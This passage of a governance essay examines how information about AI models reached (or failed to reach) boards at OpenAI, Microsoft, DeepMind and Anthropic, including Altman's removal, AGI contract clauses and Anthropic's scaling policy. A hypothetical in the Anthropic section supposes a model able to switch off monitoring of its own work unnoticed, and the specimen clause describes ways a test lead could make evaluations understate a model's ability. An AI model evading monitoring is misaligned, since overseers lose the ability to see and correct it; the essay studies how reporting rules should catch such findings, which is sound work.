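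Campbell objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful," though she did not think that the model posed a huge risk. This modest complaint is easier to defend than a claim that Microsoft endangered people in India.

Bypassing the Deployment Safety Board and failing to inform the directors were separate failures. Microsoft tested a model on users in India without the required review. If Altman had told the directors the next morning, the test would still have gone ahead unreviewed, but they could have asked who allowed it, demanded that Microsoft stop, or required written approval before the next test. Because he did not tell them, they could do none of this until an employee happened to speak up.

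If the press account is right, Altman's statement about the three enhancements was worse than saying nothing, because a director who hears that a review went well has no reason to ask whether it took place. A claim that Altman had misled the board, like the one in the Towers Watson case, would have depended partly on whether the directors were deciding anything about GPT-4 when he spoke. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, so the directors still had time to intervene.

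### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on November 6, 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department did not think a new model needed to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth, she said "No", as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

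Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

The safeguard worked because the technology chief distrusted her boss enough to make a second call. If she had been more trusting, the model might not have been reviewed, and nobody would have noticed until someone asked for the paperwork.

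Murati's testimony is strong evidence that the two men told her different things, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, because he could have misunderstood a lawyer or turned a tentative opinion into a firm one. Murati thought there was a wider problem. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered, "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). But she described her criticism as "completely management related", and she had wanted him to stay.

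Altman made the statement to a subordinate, so the directors could learn of it only if she passed it on. A duty to report safety problems to one's superior would not have helped, because she reported to Altman.

### How the evidence reached the outside directors

| Episode | Review by the Deployment Safety Board | How outside directors found out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch, November 2022 | Not part of the directors' complaint | Twitter, according to Toner |
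| GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | Approval for one of three, according to press accounts | Toner learned of it later |
| GPT-4 test in India, late 2022 | None before the test, according to Campbell | An employee in a hallway, according to Hagey |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Completed, according to Murati | Screenshots from Murati |

The directors also learned by chance that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. According to Toner, D'Angelo was at a dinner where other guests asked him about the fund, and the directors found out who owned it after he emailed the board with questions. Altman had sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* puts the fund at $175 million and reports his claim that he did not benefit from it.

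Toner also said Altman tried to change who was on the board. In April 2023 he emailed the directors that D'Angelo had too large a conflict of interest and should probably leave. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product, Poe, that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that the unacceptable conflict was close involvement with a company training its own competing models, and Quora was not doing that. Toner suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove him, because he had become a more active director after seeing GPT-4. She also blamed Altman for much of a deadlock over adding an AI safety expert to the board. He generally proposed people from commercial startups.

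Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 1, 2025), he had not thought it feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He was both a director and, as chief scientist, an officer with close knowledge of the research. A rule requiring officers to tell "the board" would have been hard to apply to him, since he could claim that at least one director, himself, already knew.

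Sutskever eventually took his concerns to Toner and the other two outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He spent about a year collecting evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), or months, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026).

The result was a 52-page memo. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the directors he had been discussing Altman with. He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make those discussions disappear, and he sent it by self-deleting email because he worried it would leak. He also sent the board a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

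One section of the memo was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). All the screenshots in that section came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through DSB review. He had also repeated what Murati told him about Altman's departure from an earlier job without checking with the executive she had heard it from. He said "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not talked to various people named in the memo.

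He had suggested that the directors talk to some of those people themselves, but he did not know whether they did. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand information should lead to further investigation.

That exchange helped OpenAI's lawyer a lot and makes the directors look careless. But Murati later confirmed the core of the secondhand GPT-4 Turbo story under oath. Sutskever also owned OpenAI shares worth billions of dollars and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little financial reason to exaggerate its chief executive's faults.

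The directors' need for secrecy made checking difficult. If they had interviewed Kwon, Altman might have found out within the hour. If three part-time directors had suddenly asked for the review records of every recent model, they would have revealed that they were investigating. An internal audit unit that already reported to the board could have asked for the same records without revealing which model it was interested in.

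### The removal and the five days after it

On November 16, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Four votes were enough because the board had shrunk to six, including Altman and Brockman. Brockman also lost his seat and then resigned.

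In their announcement the next day, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not mention India, the enhancements or any other incident. Employees, investors and journalists had to guess what he had done. One theory came from a Reuters report that staff researchers had written to the directors about a powerful advance. Toner later denied that a technological advance had frightened the board into acting.

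Murati was a witness who could have lent weight to the directors' explanation, but she would not. She pressed them for a fuller justification and feared that the company was about to collapse. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and did not realize how much the outcome depended on her.

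Murati's position is understandable. She had described a difficult boss to the directors but had not asked them to fire him. If they had published her screenshots, everyone at OpenAI would have known she was the source.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, and Murati signed first. The employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. According to a text that Heath found among the court exhibits, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that compensating employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares.

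Over the weekend the directors issued a second statement, saying that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Like the first, it named no incidents. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which Sutskever recalled Toner supporting the most, but practical obstacles quickly ended the talks.

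At a meeting during the crisis, executives told the directors that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was legally defensible, because as a director of a charity she owed her duty to the mission and not to the survival of the business, but it was a terrible thing to say to people who were afraid of losing their jobs.

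Sutskever withdrew his support for Altman's removal and signed the staff letter. He testified that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, and that he changed sides because he thought the company would be destroyed. Altman returned after five days. Toner and McCauley left the board and Sutskever lost his seat, so D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had voted for the removal to remain. Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI in 2024.

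The outside directors could fire an executive who withheld information, which was the strongest sanction available. But the staff and Microsoft could then leave them in charge of an empty company, and the directors had given neither group a reason to accept the firing. A smaller sanction might have worked better. In December 2022, for example, the directors could have barred any release of GPT-4 until the Deployment Safety Board sent its approval directly to them, and few employees would have threatened to resign over that.

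### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, a special committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the former directors removed Altman because of a breakdown in their relationship with him and a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

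WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It criticized them for removing him quickly, without first telling important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting him respond. Sutskever agreed with some of this criticism in his deposition, calling the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced the findings.

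At first sight, McCauley's deposition is hard to square with the finding about safety. She confirmed six factors in the decision:

- the failure to add an AI safety expert and other independent directors, which she said had worsened existing concerns
- Altman's statement that the Deployment Safety Board had approved the three GPT-4 enhancements
- his failure to disclose the test in India
- his failure to inform the board before ChatGPT's release
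- his false claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board
- his false claim that the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review

Four of the six concern launches or safety reviews. But a director can object to false information about a safety review without believing that the product is dangerous. Toner's testimony supports this reading, since she described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). So the finding rules out the popular story that the directors saw something terrifying and tried to stop it, but it doesn't establish that Altman told them the truth about the reviews.

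The dispute over Toner's place on the board makes her evidence harder to weigh. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Toner accused Altman of then lying to other directors to push her out. Sutskever, who was not an ally of Altman by then, thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported her removal. Altman's defenders can therefore argue that she was protecting her own seat. That would not explain the complaints from McCauley and Murati, whose seats and jobs were not in question.

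People also disagree about how far to trust the review. Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they had found Altman forthcoming over six months of nearly daily contact. McCauley doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence, but felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Zilis complained that the firm never told the public what had really happened, which she called "more concerning than anything else". Outsiders have only the company's summary, so they can't check which incidents WilmerHale examined or whose version it believed.

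### The Musk trial

Musk accused Altman and Brockman in his lawsuit of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit into a commercial business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. The suit was not about whether Altman had kept information from the directors. But Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported that Musk's lawyers used McCauley's testimony to argue that Altman had kept the board from pursuing the nonprofit's mission, and that argument was stronger if the directors had been badly informed.

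OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit structure himself and had sued only after failing to gain control of the company. Its lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Her concession damaged Musk's claim to be defending safety, but it was irrelevant to whether OpenAI's directors had known about India.

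Altman testified on May 12, 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began the cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Gold and Delouya reported that when Molo raised the directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked him to point to specific testimony or said he was not aware of them. Altman also rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Answering narrowly was sensible for a witness facing a hostile lawyer and a claim for more than $130 billion, but it did little to clarify what he had told the directors in 2022.

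On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of the suit was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

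Even a verdict for Musk would probably not have settled what Altman had to tell the directors, since jurors could have found that OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose without deciding that question. Stockholders of an ordinary Delaware company can sue an executive on its behalf, but the nonprofit had no stockholders. Such a claim would have had to come mainly from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, or from OpenAI's own board, which had reinstated him.

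## Contracts that depend on reported progress: OpenAI with Microsoft, DeepMind with Google

The OpenAI directors who, by Toner's account, learned about ChatGPT from Twitter also had the contractual power to decide whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). If they decided it had, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology, which could have cost it billions of dollars. AGI is a hypothetical system that can match or surpass people at intellectual work in general, not just at one task such as chess.

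Under a contract like this, rights change hands when a board finds that a capability exists. Directors can't make that finding alone, so someone who has tested the model has to tell them, and everyone with money at stake has a financial interest in when that happens. A joint venture, a government contract or a project shared between countries could work the same way, for example by moving a model from one partner's control to a joint board once it passed an agreed test.

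Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the wording of OpenAI's clause over seven years. His history and other press accounts yield four versions:

| Version | What would cut Microsoft's rights or payments | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI builds AGI | OpenAI's board |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI has systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Apparently still OpenAI's board |
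| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and experts verify the claim | An independent panel |
| April 2026 | No technical finding affects the payments | Nobody |

### When OpenAI's board decided

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing power, and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching ‘AGI’ clause with Microsoft*, which summarizes a press report, OpenAI's board would determine when AGI existed. The contract's AGI clause was supposed to prevent commercial misuse of the technology by leaving the nonprofit in control of it.

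Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. According to OODA Loop's summary, Microsoft would lose access to the AGI itself, so it could presumably have kept selling older models. Willison describes a broader loss of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that it is unclear which humans a system must outperform, that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that it may be impossible to measure performance at real work without releasing the system. The last problem is the worst for a reporting duty, because directors need to hear about a dangerous capability before release, and under this definition the evidence might not exist until months afterwards.

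Microsoft had a financial reason to hope nobody would ever report AGI. Nadella, its chief executive, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI, GeekWire reported. If a report of AGI had ended its access, Microsoft would have been without much of the technology it had chosen not to build itself.

OpenAI's staff had mixed incentives. The nonprofit would gain control of the technology, but staff owned shares in a business that depended on Microsoft's money and computers. A technical lead who told the board "this might be AGI" could have helped the mission but badly damaged their own finances. The company faced the same pressure, and OODA Loop reports that OpenAI discussed dropping the clause to unlock billions of dollars of further investment.

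The possibility of declaring AGI was also useful to OpenAI in negotiations with Microsoft. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* reports that OpenAI executives, including Altman, thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause at the time. An executive in OpenAI's position gains by saying that AGI is near while holding off on declaring it, because the threat loses its bargaining value once carried out.

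None of these accounts identifies a person who must tell the board that AGI has arrived. Microsoft stood to lose from a finding of AGI, yet it could know more than the outside directors who would have had to make that finding. It knew more than they did, for example, about its test of GPT-4 in India.

### A definition in dollars

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported a different definition of AGI, which Willison quotes. Under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim. According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, those profits were about $100 billion.

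This made the trigger easier to express as a number but useless as a safety warning. Suppose OpenAI had one model that could help design a pathogen and another that could run every call center in the country. Only the call-center model would bring the company closer to $100 billion. The finance chief would be the first to notice the company nearing that figure, and may know nothing about either model's dangers.

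The profit threshold is also less firm than it looks, because the reported test was the *ability* to generate the profits, which somebody would have to forecast. A system that might earn $10 billion a year would qualify if the forecast covered ten years, but not if it covered only five. If the directors still made the decision, as OODA Loop's account suggests, they would have relied on a forecast whose assumptions came from management.

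OpenAI executives who wanted to escape the Microsoft contract had a reason to forecast high profits and report them early, while those who still needed Microsoft's money had a reason to forecast cautiously. Cautious forecasts would have been awkward while raising money, because new investors want to hear about enormous profits, and Microsoft or the nonprofit could have cited what the company told those investors. Microsoft wanted the profits to be real because it was a shareholder, but it was also a licensee and so didn't want anyone to certify that OpenAI could earn them.

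The definition was a sensible protection for Microsoft. It stopped OpenAI from ending the license because of a clever demonstration, and it let Microsoft keep the license until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay investors in full. But it did not help directors find out what a model could do.

### An expert panel that checks only one kind of mistake

On October 28, 2025, the two companies announced new terms. Under them, as OpenAI (2025) explained, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. Verification would have several consequences:

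- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service, Azure, would no longer be the only one selling direct access to the models.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models that came after AGI, so it had already secured much of what the original clause would have taken away.

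The money at stake was still large. Reuters puts the revenue share at about 20%, so if OpenAI took in $20 billion in a year, verification would save it about $4 billion. Microsoft would lose that amount, but it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, so its share of OpenAI's gain would be about $1.1 billion. Ignoring tax and the timing of payments, Microsoft would be about $2.9 billion worse off that year.

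OpenAI's staff now had a reason to report AGI early. The company depended less on Microsoft because other investors were ready to pay. Reuters, citing The Information, noted that a large investment from Amazon could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) puts Amazon's planned investment at $50 billion. Under such terms, declaring AGI could bring in money from Amazon and end payments to Microsoft, just as OpenAI was preparing to go public.

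OpenAI also had reasons to wait. If the panel rejected a claim, OpenAI would look foolish or dishonest to the investors it was trying to attract. A declaration might also alarm regulators. The advantage of declaring early shrank every year, since Microsoft's research rights would expire after 2030 anyway.

The panel protected Microsoft against a false or premature claim, but it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. If a technical lead saw evidence of AGI and told nobody, or the directors learned of it and did not declare it, the panel would never meet. Microsoft had no reason to complain about such a delay, since it would keep collecting its share, and the people the system might endanger were not parties to the contract.

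In its announcement, OpenAI did not identify the panel's members, explain who would choose them or describe what evidence they could demand. If the panel saw only the evidence OpenAI selected, it would have the same problem as a part-time director. The panel was a commercial arrangement, separate from the safety conditions that state attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring.

Chief executives can use the term "AGI" loosely. Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Earlier that year Nadella had dismissed such claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and preferred to wait for the world economy to grow by 10%. Both may have believed what they said, but each favored the definition that suited his company. Altman's remark evidently did not start the verification process, because in February 2026 the companies announced that the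 definition and the process were unchanged. A contract like this needs to require formal notice, or one side could later claim that a remark on a podcast had triggered its terms.

### Payments without a trigger

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) said it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share and would keep its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI could now license the technology to others. According to the press report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, the companies did not specify the cap.

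Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft also read the terms as removing the "until AGI" condition. This is clearly right for the payments. But OpenAI did not mention the expert panel or the separate rights to research methods in its announcement, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that reaching AGI no longer has any other effect under the contract.

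Under the April terms, a technical lead who thought a model had crossed an important threshold could tell the directors without ending Microsoft's revenue share or saving OpenAI billions. This removed a bias from the decision to report. Amazon's reported condition, if still in force, would have left some reason to make that declaration early.

The old clause gave people a bad reason to argue about whether AGI existed, but it also made someone outside OpenAI care about the answer, and the companies gave up that benefit. While billions of dollars depended on AGI, a formal finding would have been hard to keep inside OpenAI, since Microsoft would have noticed the missing payments and probably had to explain them to its own shareholders. Under the April terms, the directors could reach the same conclusion without any payment changing.

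The companies could have kept a trigger but chosen one that was easier to check. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal dispute over what the bond covered. Such bonds have since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. In biotech mergers, a buyer may owe an extra payment if US regulators approve a drug by a certain date.

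The comparison with wind speed makes AI milestones look harder to manipulate than they are. Catastrophe bondholders can't change the wind, but an AI developer decides whether and when to test a model, and how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities. The drug deal is a closer comparison, because the buyer often runs the trials that determine whether it has to pay. American contract law generally stops a party from benefiting when it wrongfully prevents a condition from being met. This is only a partial answer, because somebody harmed by the delay has to find out and sue. Under the AGI clause, OpenAI was the party best placed to sue over a missing declaration, but it also controlled the tests.

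### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for $600 million in January 2014. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted Google's money and computers without giving Google sole control of any AGI they built. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, revealed that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale.

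According to Hodson's source, the agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. The source said that senior London barristers drew up the deal and that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. The agreement went further than OpenAI's clause, which would have ended Microsoft's license, in that Google would have lost control of technology its own subsidiary had built.

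This evidence is thin because Hodson attributed the terms to one unnamed person familiar with the deal, and neither company had published the text. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it, though it told him that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. Without the wording, outsiders cannot tell how the agreement defined AGI, whether the board could demand test results, or what would happen if DeepMind did not report its progress.

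Hodson did not describe any reporting duty, but the arrangement could hardly have worked without one, because the board could take control of AGI only after learning that it existed. Hassabis, who ran the company, and his senior researchers were the most likely to know. A second unnamed source told Hodson that all three founders, including Hassabis, sat on the Ethics Board, so Hassabis would have been both a likely source of the news and one of its recipients.

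DeepMind's founders had a reason to declare AGI, since that would move control from Google to a board on which they sat, and Google had a reason to resist. But DeepMind depended on Google's money. In 2017 it lost £282 million and spent £200 million on staff alone, while billing £54 million to other Alphabet companies. The Ethics Board could have owned the technology while Google still paid for the researchers and electricity, so founders who declared AGI against Google's wishes would have needed another way to meet the payroll. Their own money was also at risk. Hodson estimated Hassabis's stock at around £100 million, and a source suggested that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their payouts.

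DeepMind's health division is a better-documented case of what a review body can do without real powers. In 2016 Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel for the division, which handled sensitive patient data. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he worried that the panel was window-dressing. According to several people familiar with the event, he had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and Suleyman scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended the panel, saying that its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

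Huppert had a point, because a panel that can go to the newspapers has some power even without a vote. But that freedom also gives managers a reason to tell the panel less. Bracken's version suits a duty to report unfinished research better, because members would have the powers of directors and presumably the same confidentiality. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice.

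DeepMind's founders kept negotiating with Google for more independence. The LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, describes Suleyman as the leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Among other ideas, the founders sought a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI.

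The talks failed, and Hassabis told staff so on a video call in April 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal* as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. A report to that board would go to managers who could overrule DeepMind but had Google's products to consider, rather than to a body independent of Google.

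ChatGPT then increased the pressure to move quickly. Mallaby concluded that once consumers had taken to it, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and Hassabis told him five months later, "This is wartime." In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Leaders who think they are at war are much less likely to welcome a test that might postpone a launch.

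### A specimen clause

Suppose three organizations, which could be companies or governments, build a model together under a joint governing board. They agree on a test of 100 tasks that measures whether the model can break into well-defended networks. The following clause is an illustration, not a quotation from any agreement:

> 1. **Who reports, and to whom.** The Technical Lead must report in writing, at the same time, to every member of the Governing Board who has no management job in the project.
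> 2. **Trigger.** The Lead must report if a model solves 60 or more tasks in any run of the Agreed Test, even if the Lead considers the run faulty. The Lead must also report if the project misses a test date.
> 3. **Test dates.** The project must run the test on the first day of each month until it retires the model, and again in the week before any release.
> 4. **Time limit.** The report must arrive within three days of the result or the missed date. The Lead may add doubts but may not wait to resolve them.
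> 5. **Consequence.** No party may release the model until the Board has the latest test result, has received every report due and has voted to allow the release. A Lead who knowingly fails to report loses the post and any unpaid bonus for that year.
> 6. **Money.** A report does not change what any party owns or owes.

The words "at the same moment" matter in a joint project because the partner that employs the Lead would otherwise hear first. A government that learned of a new hacking ability a week before its partners might use that week to its own advantage. The sixth paragraph prevents the Lead's report from shifting billions of dollars between the partners, as a declaration of AGI could have done under OpenAI's 2025 terms.

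The Lead is not a party to the agreement between the three organizations, so the Lead's employment contract has to repeat the duty. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual payment that exists only to punish, so the clause does not impose a large fine. Dismissal and the loss of an unpaid bonus are easier to defend, though local employment law might still limit them.

On June 1 the model solves 63 tasks. The testers then discover that some of the tasks had leaked into its training data, so on June 3 they test it on fresh ones and it solves 55. The Lead believes the second result, and if the clause covered only "valid" results, could withhold the first in good faith. This clause requires the Lead to report the 63 to the directors by June 4. The Lead can explain the leak in the same report, and the directors can then approve a release, refuse it or pay for a third run.

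This will produce false alarms, but an unnecessary board meeting does much less harm than releasing the model by mistake. A model that solves 55% of such tasks on average will solve 60 or more in about 18% of runs by luck. Over six monthly tests with no change in ability, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%. Letting the Lead choose between runs is worse. A model that solves 65% on average falls short of 60 in about 12% of runs. If the Lead can run the test twice and report only the lower score, the chance of missing such a model rises to about 23%.

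The clause works poorly for a score of 59, because the Lead would owe no report even if the testers had watched the model invent a method of attack that none of them had seen before. The parties could add a duty to report anything else the Board would want to know. This would bring back the Lead's discretion, but the fixed score would still set a minimum for what the Lead must report.

Suppose that in late June the Lead expects the July 1 test to go badly, and a competitor plans a launch on July 10. The Lead postpones the test until July 20. Missing the test date itself triggers a duty to report, so the Lead must tell the Board by July 4. If the Lead doesn't, the Board can show that a report was due and never arrived just by checking the test schedule and its inbox. The project also can't release the model to match its competitor, because the Board has neither the report nor a current test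 result.

A cleverer Lead would run the test on time but less thoroughly. Allowing the model one attempt at each task instead of ten, or withholding software it needs, could lower a score of 63 to 50. The parties can fix the number of attempts and the tools in advance, but testers keep finding better ways to draw out what a model can do, so a fixed procedure soon becomes outdated. The Lead could also test the model informally, see that it would fail, and keep adjusting it until it scored 58 on the official day. The words "any run" would cover the informal test only if someone had kept a record of it.

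## Anthropic: reports to the board and the trust under a company policy

At least every six months, Anthropic's chief executive and one other employee must send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a written account of how dangerous the company's models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires this. The policy is voluntary, and the company first issued it in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps a small group make biological weapons or one that sabotages the company's own research.

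### Who must tell whom

Anthropic calls the written account a Risk Report. It gives test results, describes the safeguards and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide whether development or release can go ahead. They don't have to share the report with the board and the trust until they have approved it. They must then also share their decision and the colleagues' criticism.

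| Subject | Who reports or proposes | Board | Trust | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report and decision to proceed | Chief executive and scaling officer | Told | Told | "Promptly" after approval |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | Chief executive and scaling officer | Must approve | Must approve | None stated |
| Test results and plans between reports | Nobody named | Not mentioned | Briefed | "Regularly" |
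| Staff complaints about possible breaches of the policy | Nobody named | Told | Not mentioned | Every quarter |
| Confirmed breach with a material safety risk | Nobody named | Told | Not mentioned | "Promptly" |
| Changes to the policy | Chief executive and scaling officer | Must approve | Consulted | Before the change |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Nobody named | Consulted | Must approve | Before the review |

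The board and the trust can block a decision to proceed with a risky model only if a major role in that decision is played by the argument that the model adds little danger because competitors' models are already about as dangerous. Both bodies must then approve the Risk Report. Anthropic's executives largely control whether this approval is required, since they could defend the same decision by pointing to the company's safeguards instead. The colleagues' criticism might expose such a choice, because directors and trustees receive it too.

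Directors would find it hard to prove that a report was late, because "promptly" could mean two days or two months. An outside reviewer must receive the report within a week after the board does, but that deadline doesn't make executives submit it to the board any sooner.

The terms on staff complaints are firmer but also have gaps. If a complaint concerns the scaling officer, at least one director must receive it. That director could be the chief executive, and no similar rule covers complaints about the chief executive. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an updated complaints procedure that added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something broke the policy.

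Under the May 2025 version of the policy, executives who decided to deploy a model had to share that decision, and the test report behind it, with the board and the trust before going ahead. The policy was rewritten in February 2026, and the current text doesn't require them to do this before deployment. Anthropic also doesn't produce a Risk Report for each new model, so the board can receive its first full report on a model after the model is already on sale.

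In April 2026, after the rewrite, Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also made regular briefings a formal requirement.

### From a test result to the trustees

Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on August 10, so the next one is due by February 10. On September 1, testers find that a new model, which staff already use inside the company, can switch off the monitoring of its own work without anyone noticing. The finding then has to pass five decisions:

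1. The head of testing decides whether the result is sound enough to pass on. The policy sets no score that would force the issue.
2. Managers decide whether the model's risks "significantly exceed" those of models that Anthropic has already analyzed in public. If they do, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days.
3. The experts drafting the next Risk Report decide how prominently to describe the finding.
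4. The chief executive and the scaling officer decide whether to approve the report.
5. The same two executives decide how soon "promptly" is.

If the managers conclude on September 1 that the risk is significantly greater, the analysis must be public by October 1. The 30 days begin only when they reach that conclusion, so ordering more tests first also postpones the deadline. If they reach it only while preparing the February report, the board may wait more than five months. If they never reach it, and the model isn't doing large-scale research entirely on its own, the report doesn't have to cover the model.

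The tester couldn't easily use the complaints procedure to get around these decisions, because the procedure covers breaches of the policy and everyone may have followed the policy up to this point.

The policy also requires executives only to publish the 30-day analysis, not to send it to the board. The same applies when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports. Executives could comply fully even if a director learned of the danger from the company's website, much as Toner said she learned of ChatGPT from Twitter.

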